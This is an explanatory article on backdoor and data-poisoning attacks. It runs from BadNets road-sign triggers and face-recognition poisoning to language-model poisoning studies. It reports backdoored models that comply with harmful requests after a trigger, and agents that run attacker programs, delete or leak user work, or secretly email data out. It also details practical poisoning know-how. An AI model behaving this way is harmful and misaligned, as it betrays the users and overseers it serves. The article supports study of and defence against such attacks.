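In the random-target attack, the researchers gave each poisoned image a random wrong label, so about half of the stickered stop signs in the training set were labelled "speed limit" and the other half "warning". Because the network can't predict which label a given image will have, its loss is lowest when it gives each wrong class a probability near 50% and the correct class a probability near zero. It has to recognise the real sign to rule out the correct class, as in the all-to-all attack on digits.

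Gu and colleagues gave results for the yellow square, and this time they also tested the honest network on stickered signs of every class:

| | Honest, no sticker | BadNet, no sticker | Honest, sticker | BadNet, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 87.8% | 87.8% | 81.3% | 0.8% |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 83.2% | 72.6% | 0.8% |
| Warning signs | 91.0% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 1.9% |
| Average | 90.0% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 1.3% |

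The honest network's 87.8% on stop signs differs from the 89.7% in the earlier results. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because the weights that reproduce all the other averages give the honest network an average of 90.0% if 89.7% is used for stop signs, but only 89.4% if 87.8% is used.

The BadNet classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. But the stickers also cut the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, although it had not been trained to respond to them. Its accuracy fell most on speed-limit signs, by 15.7 points. A yellow sticker may make a white sign look a little like a yellow warning sign, though Gu and colleagues offer no explanation. Because the stickers affect even the honest network, the fair measure of the backdoor is the 80.7-point gap between the two networks' accuracy on stickered signs.

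This comparison is easy to lose. For their own version of the attack, Liu and colleagues defined the success rate as

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{backdoor}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the two symbols stand for a network's accuracy on stickered and on plain signs. Their BadNet scored 99.2%, with a clean accuracy of 85%. The original BadNet would score $1 - 1.3/86.4$, or 98.5%. By the same formula the honest network scores $1 - 82.0/90.0$, or 8.9%, with no backdoor at all. For an attack with such a large effect, the difference hardly matters. For a weak one, much of the apparent success could come from the sticker simply getting in the way.

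The random-target attack also reduced accuracy on clean signs more than the single-target attack with the same yellow square. The BadNet's accuracy was 3.6 points below the honest network's, a drop five times as large, though Gu and colleagues called it "only marginally lower." The drop may have been larger because the network had the harder task of learning a second response for all three kinds of sign.

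### The Post-it photograph

The results above all come from triggers pasted into image files. Gu and colleagues also tested a physical trigger by sticking a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. The BadNet classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The test did not use a car. The researchers made sure there were no cars in the area while they took the pictures, and they removed the note afterwards.

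The 95% is the network's confidence in its answer for that photograph, not a success rate over many photographs. The researchers reported the result of only one, which doesn't show how reliable the trigger is, since a trigger that worked only half the time could easily have produced it. They also didn't report how the honest network classified the same photograph, or how the BadNet classified the sign before they put the note on it.

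Even so, the photograph shows something the larger tests could not, which is that a BadNet trained on digitally pasted squares responded to a real paper note in ordinary daylight. The training squares were flat and always faced the camera. This result makes it plausible that a digital trigger can stand in for a physical one during training. Later researchers needed many more photographs to find out how often this works and from what distance.

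In 2019, Gu and colleagues published a longer version in the journal *IEEE Access*, with Kang Liu as an additional author. They called the photograph the first real-world demonstration of a backdoor attack on traffic-sign detection. They also wrote that, more than 90% of the time, their BadNets misread stop signs that had a yellow Post-it note attached. But that figure comes from the pasted squares, and nobody had measured how often the physical attack succeeded.

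Press coverage went further than the experiments. NYU's *Researchers Built an Invisible Backdoor to Hack AI’s Decisions* (2017), which quotes the Quartz article, described a way to manipulate the AI "that powers self-driving cars". The researchers had tested a sign detector they trained themselves and had not connected it to any steering or braking system.

### The neurons that detect the sticker

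Gu and colleagues next looked for the part of the network that recognised the trigger. Unlike the digit networks, the road-sign networks had no first-layer filters devoted to it. The researchers attributed this partly to signs and triggers appearing at many scales and angles in the images. A first-layer filter covers only a small patch of fixed size, so it can match a single bright pixel in a corner but not a square that may be two pixels wide in one image and fifteen in the next. The researchers suggested that the network might detect the trigger over several layers, by combining edges and patches of colour.

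The remark about angles does not fit their method. They had been unable to tilt the triggers, so the pasted squares varied in size but not in orientation. The 2019 version repeats the remark but drops the suggestion about building up a detector.

The BadNets researchers found neurons in the fifth and last convolutional layer that responded to the trigger. Using the BadNet from the random-target attack, they averaged each neuron's output over many clean images and over stickered images, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons stood out. The researchers reported that these neurons were active "if and only if" the trigger was present, and that the sticker did not affect the other neurons.

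Averages can't quite support such a strong statement, because a neuron that responds strongly to stickers and weakly to a few ordinary signs would look almost inactive in an average over clean images. But Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in the last convolutional layer of a face-recognition network, whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and in a speech-recognition network triggered by a particular noise. They inferred that the backdoor used some of the capacity that the networks didn't need for their ordinary task. This suggested removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images as a defence, but they also showed that an attacker can train a backdoor that evades it.

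The discovery also helped the attacker. Developers who adapt a trained network to a new task often keep the convolutional layers and retrain only the rest, which would leave neurons in the last convolutional layer unchanged.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

In the last experiment, the victim wants a detector for Swedish signs. She downloads a BadNet trained on American signs from a public collection, unaware that it has a backdoor, and adapts it by transfer learning. Her training data contain no stickered signs or false labels.

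The Swedish images came from a collection described in Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset* (2011). Researchers recorded more than 20,000 frames with a dashboard camera along 350 km of road and labelled every fifth frame. In these frames, a 90 cm speed sign 30 m away is about 50 pixels wide, so a real Post-it note on it would be about four pixels wide.

Gu and colleagues sorted the signs into five classes. Since the American network had only three outputs, they enlarged the last layer to five and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch, but left the convolutional layers unchanged. For comparison, they adapted an American network trained without the backdoor in the same way.

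| Swedish signs | Honest, no sticker | BadNet, no sticker | Honest, sticker | BadNet, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5% | 74.0% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| Mandatory | 55.3% | 69.0% | 50.5% | 46.7% |
| Prohibitory | 89.7% | 85.8% | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Warning | 68.1% | 63.5% | 50.8% | 40.9% |
| Other | 59.3% | 61.4% | 56.9% | 44.2% |
| Average | 72.7% | 74.9% | 70.2% | 61.6% |

The backdoor survived in the Swedish BadNet, but it was much weaker. The Swedish BadNet classified 61.6% of stickered signs correctly, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. The American BadNet had classified 1.3% correctly.

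The Swedish BadNet beat the honest network by 2.2 points on clean signs, so the victim would have had no reason for suspicion. A backdoor wouldn't obviously help with Swedish signs, so the lead probably reflects chance differences between two training runs. If so, differences of a couple of points elsewhere in this experiment don't mean much either.

The sticker lowered the BadNet's accuracy by 13.3 points and the honest network's by 2.5, so the backdoor accounts for the other 10.8 points of the BadNet's drop. The effect varied a lot between classes. On information signs, stickers lowered the BadNet's accuracy by 11.6 points but slightly raised the honest network's. On warning signs, the BadNet lost 22.6 points and the honest network lost 17.3, so most of the BadNet's drop there was not due to the backdoor.

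The researchers confirmed that the three groups of trigger neurons still fired when a Swedish sign had a sticker on it. The network had lost the link from those neurons to an answer because the victim had replaced the fully connected layers that contained it. The worked example with the sticker weight suggests why accuracy suffered anyway. A weight attached to an input that is always zero receives no gradient, so training does not correct it. If the trigger neurons are inactive on clean Swedish signs, the new weights leading out of them stay close to their random starting values. A sticker then sends a strong signal through these untrained weights, which adds an arbitrary amount to each class's score and sometimes changes the answer.

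This would also explain why the attacker can no longer choose which wrong answer the network gives. Gu and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the adapted network was accurate on clean signs and inaccurate on stickered ones. They did not try to make the network mistake one particular kind of Swedish sign for another.

### Amplifying the trigger neurons

If the damage comes from a signal that passes through untrained weights, a stronger signal should do more damage. Gu and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights leading into the American BadNet's trigger neurons by a factor $k$ and repeated the Swedish retraining with each new version. The attacker would change the weights by hand before offering the network for download. This requires direct access to the weights, so it goes beyond data poisoning.

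In the 2019 version they say that they multiplied the biases of these neurons as well. The results are identical in the two versions, so the earlier description was presumably incomplete. The biases make a difference to what $k$ means. The neurons in this layer output $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$, and for any positive $k$

$$\phi\big(k(wa + b)\big) = k\,\phi(wa + b)$$

so scaling both weights and bias makes the neuron's output exactly $k$ times as large. A neuron whose output is zero stays at zero.

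| $k$ | No sticker | Sticker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Amplification made the attack more effective, with most of the gain at low factors. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 widened the accuracy gap between plain and stickered signs by 8.3 percentage points. Beyond 50, the gap hardly widened, and more amplification mainly lowered the network's accuracy on both kinds of sign.

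The falling clean accuracy contradicts the claim that the trigger neurons fire only when there is a sticker. If their output had been zero on every clean Swedish image, multiplying it would have left accuracy on those images near 74.9%, apart from chance differences between runs. The steady fall to 59.4% means that at least some of these neurons also respond to ordinary Swedish road scenes, though the response may be weak until it is multiplied by 100.

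### Where the 25% comes from

In their abstract, Gu and colleagues write that the backdoor can persist when someone retrains the network for another task, and that the trigger then causes an average drop in accuracy of 25%. They do not mention amplification there, and a reader would naturally suppose that the 25% describes what is left of an ordinary BadNet after retraining. The tables allow several comparisons:

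| Comparison | Subtraction | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BadNet, without and with the sticker | 74.9 − 61.6 | 13.3 |
| Amplified BadNet ($k = 20$), without and with the sticker | 68.3 − 45.1 | 23.2 |
| Honest network and amplified BadNet, both with the sticker | 70.2 − 45.1 | 25.1 |
| Honest network without the sticker, amplified BadNet with it | 72.7 − 45.1 | 27.6 |

The third subtraction gives the published figure. It sensibly removes the harm that a sticker does to any network. But it compares two networks, while the paper's introduction describes a single network that "performs 25% worse on average" when the trigger is present. For one network with and without the sticker, accuracy drops by 23.2 points, or 13.3 if the attacker has not edited the weights. The 25% is also a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, 45.1% is about 36% lower than 70.2%.

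The BadNets paper reports that amplification by a factor of 20 lowers accuracy on clean images by 3%, but this figure is hard to reproduce from the paper's results. The amplified BadNet scored 68.3% on clean signs, 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 points below the BadNet before amplification.

The 2019 version leaves every road-sign number unchanged, including the 25% and the 3%. Its main new experiment concerns the security of a second public collection of models. It also defines the attacker's goals in transfer learning more strictly, but the results don't meet them. The adapted network is supposed to disagree with a clean one on every input that contains the trigger, but with $k = 20$ it still labelled 45.1% of stickered signs correctly.

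The attacker's network is also supposed to remain accurate on its original task, so that a user who tests it before adapting it finds nothing wrong. Neither version of the paper reports how well the amplified networks recognised American signs. On Swedish signs, the amplified network was 68.3% accurate, compared with 72.7% for an honest network. The victim would have no way of knowing about this 4.4-point loss unless she had also trained an honest network.

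## How much must an attacker control?

An attacker can plant a backdoor with far less control over training than the dishonest trainer in BadNets had. In some experiments, attackers succeeded by adding a few dozen photographs or a few hundred documents to the training data, without knowing anything about the model or the rest of the data. An attacker needs more poisoned examples to hide them well or to plant a complicated behaviour that will survive later training.

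### The dishonest trainer and the Caffe Model Zoo

The BadNets attacker ran the whole training process, whereas earlier researchers had usually let the attacker control only a fixed share of the data. Gu and colleagues thought the older assumption made sense for models that need little enough computation to train in-house, but not for deep networks.

BadNets then examines how such an attacker could distribute a finished network. The most popular source of pretrained models at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki for users of the program Caffe. It listed 39 models, mostly for recognising things such as flowers, faces and makes of car. An entry typically linked to a short file on the code-sharing site GitHub that gave a download address for the weights and a checksum, which is a short code computed from a file. Almost any change to the file changes its checksum, so if a user's download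 produces the listed one, she has the file the entry describes.

An attacker could edit the wiki, either to add a backdoored model or to point an existing entry at his own file. He could list a correct checksum for the backdoored weights, so checking it would not help. He could also break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file during an unencrypted download. The file would then not match its listed checksum, but only users who checked would find out. Caffe's download script did check, but people who downloaded a model by hand might not, and 22 of the linked files had no listed checksum.

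The checksum for Network in Network, a popular image model, did not match the file that people were downloading. The entry had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues did not suspect tampering. The owner had changed the checksum once before, and they guessed that the owner had since updated the weights and forgotten to change it again.

The audit therefore found no backdoored model, but it showed that users could overlook a changed file for a long time. A bad file could also have spread beyond Caffe, because conversion scripts ported Caffe models to TensorFlow, Keras and several other frameworks. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which show who published a file. Signatures would stop an outsider from replacing someone else's model, but they wouldn't protect users from a publisher who planted the backdoor.

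### An attacker who only adds examples

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only slip some labelled images into the training data and never sees the model or the rest of the data. Their example was a company that uses face recognition to let staff into its buildings. One dishonest person on the team that collects the photographs could carry out the attack and then enter as somebody else.

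A face-recognition network called DeepID was trained on about 600,000 video stills of 1,283 people. An attack counted as a success only if the network named the target person with a probability above 85%.

| Trigger | Planted images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One particular photograph | 5 | 100% |
| Glasses pasted onto any face | 57 | about 90% |
| Random pattern blended over the whole image | 115 | 97.4% |

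In all three cases, clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the honest network's 97.8%.

The first result is less alarming than it sounds, because the network had to do little more than memorise a picture. The researchers planted five slightly noisy copies of one photograph under the wrong name, then tested the network on the original and 20 more noisy copies. The network gave that wrong name to every test image in all ten repeats. The glasses needed about ten times as many planted images because they had to work on any face.

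The gap in poisoning rate between this attack and Gu and colleagues' digit attack is smaller than the overall percentages suggest. Fifty-seven images are only about 0.01% of 600,000, whereas the lowest rate Gu and colleagues mention for their attack is 10%. But all 57 were labelled with the target's name, and the average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 images, so roughly one in ten of the pictures with that label would have shown somebody else in glasses.

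The amount of poison needed also depended on how the victim trained the network. In a second experiment, the researchers took VGG-Face, a 37-layer network already trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. Sunglasses now needed 230 planted images to pass 90%. A faint picture of Hello Kitty needed 1,154, compared with 230 against DeepID, but the random pattern needed only 11. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can't tell in advance which trigger will need the fewest planted images.

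Chen and colleagues also tried real glasses, photographing five friends in them from five angles. The attack needed some real photographs among the planted images, so for each friend the researchers planted 20 photographs of the other four, plus up to 180 edited images. With sunglasses, the attack worked on every photograph of two of the friends after only 40 planted images, but it still failed on some photographs of the other three after 200. Reading glasses were less reliable. An attacker who wants a physical trigger may therefore need to own the object and photograph it on several people before poisoning any data.

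### Hiding the trigger

A reviewer who looked through the training images would notice a bright yellow square on a stop sign. Chen and colleagues made their triggers harder to see by blending them into the photograph:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $k$ is an image of the trigger, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the blend, from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a Hello Kitty trigger shows up like a watermark, but a pattern of random pixels is hard to notice.

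A faint trigger is also harder for the network to detect. The researchers planted 115 images with the random pattern at a strength of 0.2. After training, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time when they used the pattern at a strength of 0.5, but only 53.7% of the time at 0.2 and 1.8% at 0.1.

The attacker can partly avoid this drawback by keeping the trigger faint in the training data, where somebody may inspect it, and using it at full strength afterwards. Chen and colleagues blended purple sunglasses into 57 training images at a strength of 0.2, and faces with the sunglasses at full strength then fooled the network more than 90% of the time. Black-framed reading glasses were much less effective. With 57 images, the large version worked only 7.3% of the time, and the researchers estimated that black frames needed about ten times as much poison as the sunglasses. They thought this might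 be because sunglasses cover more of the face.

Faint training triggers have one advantage, which is that they work better when the attacker also wants the trigger to be faint in use. With 577 planted images and a trigger strength of 0.1 in use, the random pattern worked 28.0% of the time if its strength in training had also been 0.1, but only 6.8% of the time if it had been 0.2. Flynn's group later explained this effect with linear models.

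Blending hides the trigger but not the false label. The planted images in these experiments showed many different people, all labeled with one person's name, so a reviewer who compared faces with names could have found them even if the pattern was invisible. But when Chen and colleagues tried a crude automatic check, removing the 5% of images that differed most from the average image, they caught none of the poison from either of the two attacks they tested it on.

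### Keeping the labels correct

In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. If he wants the network to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, he adds correctly labelled images of speed-limit signs with stickers to the training data and leaves the stop-sign images unchanged. He hopes the network will learn to treat the sticker as evidence of a speed-limit sign.

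The worked example with the sticker weight shows why this takes more poison. Each planted sign raises the weight by the difference between its label, 1, and the probability $p$ that the model already gives to "speed limit". For a stickered stop sign with a false label, $p$ starts at 1.8%, so the sign raises the weight by 0.982. For a stickered speed-limit sign, $p$ starts at 98.2% because the model already recognizes the sign by its shape, so the sign raises the weight by only 0.018.

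| Sticker weight $w_s$ | Push from a falsely labelled stop sign | Push from a correctly labelled speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

At the start, the attacker would need about 55 clean-label signs to move the weight as much as one false label does. By the time the weight reaches 4, where the attack begins to work, the attacker would need about 1,500. These ratios come from a model with only two inputs and are not estimates for a real network, but clean-label signs will have less influence than false labels wherever the natural features already explain the label.

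The attacker can recover some of the push by making the planted signs hard to recognise. If he blurred the speed-limit signs until the model gave them even odds, each would start with a push of 0.5. But a reviewer might notice a set of blurred signs that all have stickers.

### The 250-document result

Developers train language models mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to describe the poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. Larger models seemed harder to attack because they train on more text, so the same share meant more poisoned documents. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% would be roughly 150,000 documents.

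Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times.

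The researchers used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They chose this behaviour partly because they could test it on a raw model that had not yet been turned into an assistant. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict, increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

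With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it learned the backdoor about as well.

### Number or share?

We would expect this from the worked example, where only correctly labeled signs with stickers weakened the backdoor. If a trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary writing, even an enormous amount of ordinary writing contains no examples that contradict the poisoned ones.

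Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The other setting was fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Every dataset also contained as many harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples, each followed by a refusal. Like the plain stop signs in the worked example, these taught the model to change its behaviour only when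 the trigger was present. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

How the poisoned examples are distributed across training also matters. A model learns from its data in batches, updating its weights after each one. When the researchers put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that it takes a certain number of updates on poisoned data to implant the backdoor, which would make spreading the examples across many batches more efficient than concentrating them in a few. Later training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

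The figure of 250 is not a general threshold, because it is only the smallest number that worked among the three the researchers tried, and the behaviour they tested was among the simplest an attacker could want. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

### Getting poison onto the web and into the data

An outsider who wants to poison a language model has to get his documents into its training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was practical. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. This is an upper estimate, but it is far more text than 250 documents contain.

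Wikipedia is convenient to study, but it makes up only a small part of most training sets. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier work for concentrating on such well-known sources and for ignoring what happens to the poison on its way into a dataset. Developers filter the pages they collect, which removes some of the planted text. Their method, HalfLife, estimates how much of it gets through both collection and filtering. They concluded that an attacker could use public discussion areas on other people's websites, without needing a site of his own or the ability to edit an encyclopedia.

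### From gibberish to commands

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but one in an agent, a model that can run commands and edit files by itself, could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text alone could create such a backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent through three further stages of training, using only clean data. The attacker in this scenario contributes documents and knows nothing about the model or the later stages.

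The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on the targeted company's computers, so an ordinary request from the victim could set off the backdoor.

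The 4-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 92.7% with the file paths and 10.5% with the rare string. These figures are not comparable with the attack success rates for image models. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it produced the malicious command at least once. An agent that did so in only 8% of its attempts could score this high, because

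$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93$$

They defend the measure by arguing that a working agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker has to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attacker with many potential victims and plenty of time, but the measure is less informative about what would happen on any one occasion.

The attack also used far more than 250 poisoned documents, since 0.1% came to about 500,000. In a smaller experiment with 2,500, the agent produced the command for 1.4% of the prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The researchers ran this experiment only once and only with the rare string, which was the weaker trigger at full dose. The result with 50,000 documents was even lower, at 0.8%, so chance plays a large part in numbers this small. The researchers did not try the file-path trigger with less poison, and a few thousand documents might work better with it.

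The amount of poison needed therefore depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do and on what training comes afterwards. A determined attacker may still be able to plant half a million documents, since 0.1% is below the 0.27% that Carlini's group considered possible. Filters would not easily find these documents, because the most effective ones looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, and contained no imitation conversations.

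Larger models were more vulnerable. With the same training text and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. This may help explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant in the earlier study, where larger models also received more clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution of the poison.

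### Poisoned models for download

An attacker who publishes his own model regains most of the BadNets trainer's power. Many developers now release the weights of their language models, and others fine-tune them and post the results online, much as people once did with image networks in the Caffe Model Zoo. But a user may now give the downloaded model permission to run commands on her computer.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) backdoored two small models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, for use as coding agents. The trigger was a keyword that the agent came across while working, for example in a file. Depending on the version, the agent then deleted the user's work, leaked their commands to the attacker or opened their machine to remote control. The researchers tested the agents on tasks like those in the training data and on five public software projects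 that were not in that data.

| Poisoning rate | Success on familiar kinds of task | Success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | some | 0% |
| 25% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

The rates are relative to the clean data. The researchers also added a clean copy of each poisoned example, so at the highest rate poisoned examples made up a quarter of the final training set.

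These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that the share of poison hardly matters. The clean data consisted of about 2,400 solved tasks throughout, so raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 50% also raised the number of poisoned examples from roughly 240 to 1,200. We can't tell from this experiment whether the share or the number made the difference. The experiment does show that a backdoor can look reliable on familiar tasks and fail completely on others, which is a reason for caution about any attack tested only on data similar to its training set. Neither the number nor the share is much of an obstacle for an attacker who publishes his own model.

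The attacker's difficulty is keeping the model good enough for people to want it. Planting the backdoor lowered the smaller model's score on a test of command-line tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%. After further training on ordinary tasks, the score rose to 35.6%, and the backdoor succeeded 96.2% of the time on unfamiliar projects. Syros and colleagues point out that victims would then have a reason to prefer the backdoored model. However, the comparison favors that model because the original had not received the extra training. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the backdoored model still scored slightly lower than the original, at 40.9% against 42.9%.

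An attacker can publish a poisoned dataset instead of a whole model. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that both poisoned datasets and poisoned models could let an attacker run commands on a victim's machine. An attacker who supplies only a dataset has less control, because the victim chooses and trains the model.

At the other extreme, an attacker with access to the weights may not need poisoned data at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the company's researchers backdoored a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, involves no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Gu and colleagues had also edited weights by hand, but only to strengthen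 a backdoor they had already created with poisoned images. Microsoft found that advanced agents could spot the unusual weights left by the new method.

Tampering with a published model can also be cheap. In July 2026, the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to the Russian news report *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026). Ten training examples were enough to make the model regularly write code with a security hole that could let an attacker run commands, even when the requests concerned unfamiliar subjects.

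Antipov calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the model wrote unsafe code whatever the request, an ordinary security check of its output could have exposed it, a weakness BadNets was designed to avoid. Ten examples may also have been enough because a behaviour is easier to learn when the model doesn't have to distinguish triggered requests from others. Paxton-Fear, like Hu and colleagues, found larger models easier to alter than small ones, but Syros and colleagues saw no consistent difference between the two sizes they tested.

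Antipov also describes an earlier demonstration that did require a trigger. David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at Origin, built a model that stole data when its user gave it work on drug development. It sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. Because the trigger was the subject of the work, Kaplan didn't need to place a keyword where the model would read it, and a company that tested the model on other subjects would have seen nothing wrong.

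## Would a sticker work on a real road?

A real sticker can trigger a backdoor, even when the camera is in a moving car. When researchers filmed signs from the road and ran backdoored detectors on the footage, the detectors often reported the sign the attacker wanted, though many also reported the true sign. Success depends on the distance to the sign, the type of detector, and whether the attacker wants to relabel the sign or hide it from the detector. None of the road-sign studies attacked the recognition system a manufacturer had built into a car.

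### Why a road is harder than an image file

An attacker who pastes a trigger into an image file decides exactly which pixels the network receives. On a road he controls only the sticker. An object of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears in the image with a width of about

$$w = \frac{f\,W}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ depends on the camera. For the dashboard camera behind the Swedish dataset, $f$ is about 1,670, so a 7.6 cm Post-it note on a 90 cm sign would look like this:

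| Distance | Width of the sign | Width of the note |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 30 m | 50 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 60 m | 25 pixels | 2 pixels |

At 60 km/h a car covers the last 30 m in 1.8 seconds, so the sticky note would be little more than a speck in the camera image until just before the car passed the sign. A sharper camera would show it clearly sooner.

A yellow square pasted into an image also has the same colour every time, but a paper one changes colour between sun and shade, looks narrower from the side and blurs when the camera shakes. These changes affect faint triggers most. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *DETOUR* that poor light, imperfect printing or a partly blocked view can weaken a blended trigger until it fails.

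Detectors add another difficulty because the trigger can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size. Liu and colleagues trained a DETR detector to label every object "person" when a small patch appeared in the top left corner of the image. When they tried the patch in 144 positions across the image, the attack worked only about 4% of the time on average, and making the patch up to four times as wide hardly helped. A 50-pixel patch left in its original corner succeeded 87% of the time at the size used in training, and noticeably less often when they enlarged or shrank it.

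Gu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scaling each pasted sticker to its sign, so that its size and position varied throughout training. In *DETOUR*, the attacker goes further by photographing a mug from several directions and pasting it into the training images at many sizes and in many places. The paper reports a 71% improvement in attack success, averaged across positions. However, it studies general-purpose detectors, not a car's own system, and its example of a real deployment is a camera filming boxes.

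### Everyday objects as triggers

The first large test with real objects as triggers used faces. Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with a phone. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs and one of seven triggers in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

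The researchers followed the BadNets method, but used real photographs of people wearing the trigger instead of edited ones. They took three networks already trained on faces and retrained the last two layers on their own data, with a poisoning rate of 25%, or about 140 poisoned photographs. They repeated each attack ten times, using each volunteer once as the target class. The table gives the average attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

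| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

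Without a backdoor, the networks identified 99% to 100% of clean photographs correctly. On VGG16, every trigger except the earrings succeeded more than 90% of the time, with a negligible effect on clean accuracy. The paper's summary doesn't limit this result to VGG16, but on DenseNet the white tape succeeded only 81% of the time. On both networks other than VGG16, the dots lowered clean accuracy by nine or ten percentage points, which a careful user might notice.

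The earrings failed because of their position rather than their size, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well. Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph influenced the network's answer and found that it relied on the middle of the face, even after an attacker had trained it to respond to earrings. When they used photo editing to move the triggers, earrings succeeded 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it, a bandana 98% and 72%, and sunglasses 99% and 81%. A network that already relies on one area of an image is hard to train on a trigger outside that area. This suggests that a sticker would work better on a road sign than on its pole.

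The sunglasses and the bandana kept working as triggers when the researchers blurred or compressed the test photographs or added noise to them, even where the network had begun to misidentify ordinary faces. Some of the smaller triggers lost their effect at about the same rate as the network lost its accuracy.

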